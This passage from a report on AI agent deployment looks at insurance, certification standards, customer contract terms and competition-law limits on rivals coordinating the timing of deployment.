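Many agents also run on the same few models, so one bad update could cause claims from thousands of firms in the same week, whereas house fires in different towns are mostly independent. An insurer can limit how much it covers on any single model, but this limits how many firms it can insure. Mandatory incident reports that include the number of agents in use would improve the data. For now, the questions an insurer asks before offering cover are probably more useful to the manufacturer than the premium.

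### Making it safer to wait

#### Certificates and customers

A firm loses less by delaying deployment if customers avoid rivals whose agents lack controls. Customers usually can't inspect those controls, so they need a certificate or evidence they can demand in a contract.

The best-known AI certificate follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An auditor checks that the organisation has a system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. Knight had many of these too. The certificate doesn't show that the manufacturer's agent will be unable to change a bank account number. A newer private standard, AIUC-1, is specifically for agents and includes repeated technical tests, so it comes closer to showing what a customer needs to know.

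Certificates soon go out of date, because a vendor can change the model the next day. They also favour large firms. If an audit costs £30,000, a company with 300 agents pays £100 per agent, while one with three pays £10,000. A vendor could have its product certified once for all its customers, which would remove most of the disadvantage for small firms. But that audit would cover only the product, so it wouldn't have found the token that PocketOS left in a file its agent could read.

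A large customer can ask for more exact terms. A hospital group that buys from both the distributor and its rival could require that each supplier's agent have no access to other customers' prices, ask to see the test results, and require notice of any breach within 24 hours. If both suppliers have to meet the same terms, neither loses the hospital's business by delaying deployment until it meets them. Small customers don't have that power, and a supplier with 40 large customers may receive 40 different questionnaires. A common standard would reduce the paperwork, which is one reason for firms to write one together.

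#### Agreements between rivals

Structured Retail Products' *Singapore's MAS publishes AI risk management toolkit* reports that MAS brought together 24 banks, insurers and other firms to write a toolkit for managing AI risk, including the risk from agents. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes part of the toolkit as a companion to the MAS guidelines. Large firms may write such standards to suit themselves, for example by requiring software that only they have. Including small firms and letting anyone propose an equivalent control reduces that risk.

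These firms agreed on how to control AI but did not agree on when to deploy it. An agreement on timing would do more to end a race to deploy first, but it could be illegal because firms that promise each other to delay a better service are limiting competition.

Good intentions may not protect competitors who agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

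A European case shows why regulators are suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing it. The three companies had met legitimately to develop technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, but they also agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. Firms that met to set a minimum standard for AI agents could also be tempted to agree not to exceed it.

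Competition law can permit an open, voluntary standard that any firm may exceed. EU law also permits some restrictive agreements if they benefit consumers enough, but the firms have to prove the benefit. A firm can break the law just by telling a rival its confidential launch date, even though in a coordination game that reassurance would let both firms wait.

The distributor and its rival could instead ask a regulator to set the minimum controls and a common start date, as the SEC did for brokers. Each would then report its progress to the regulator without needing to know the other's plans.
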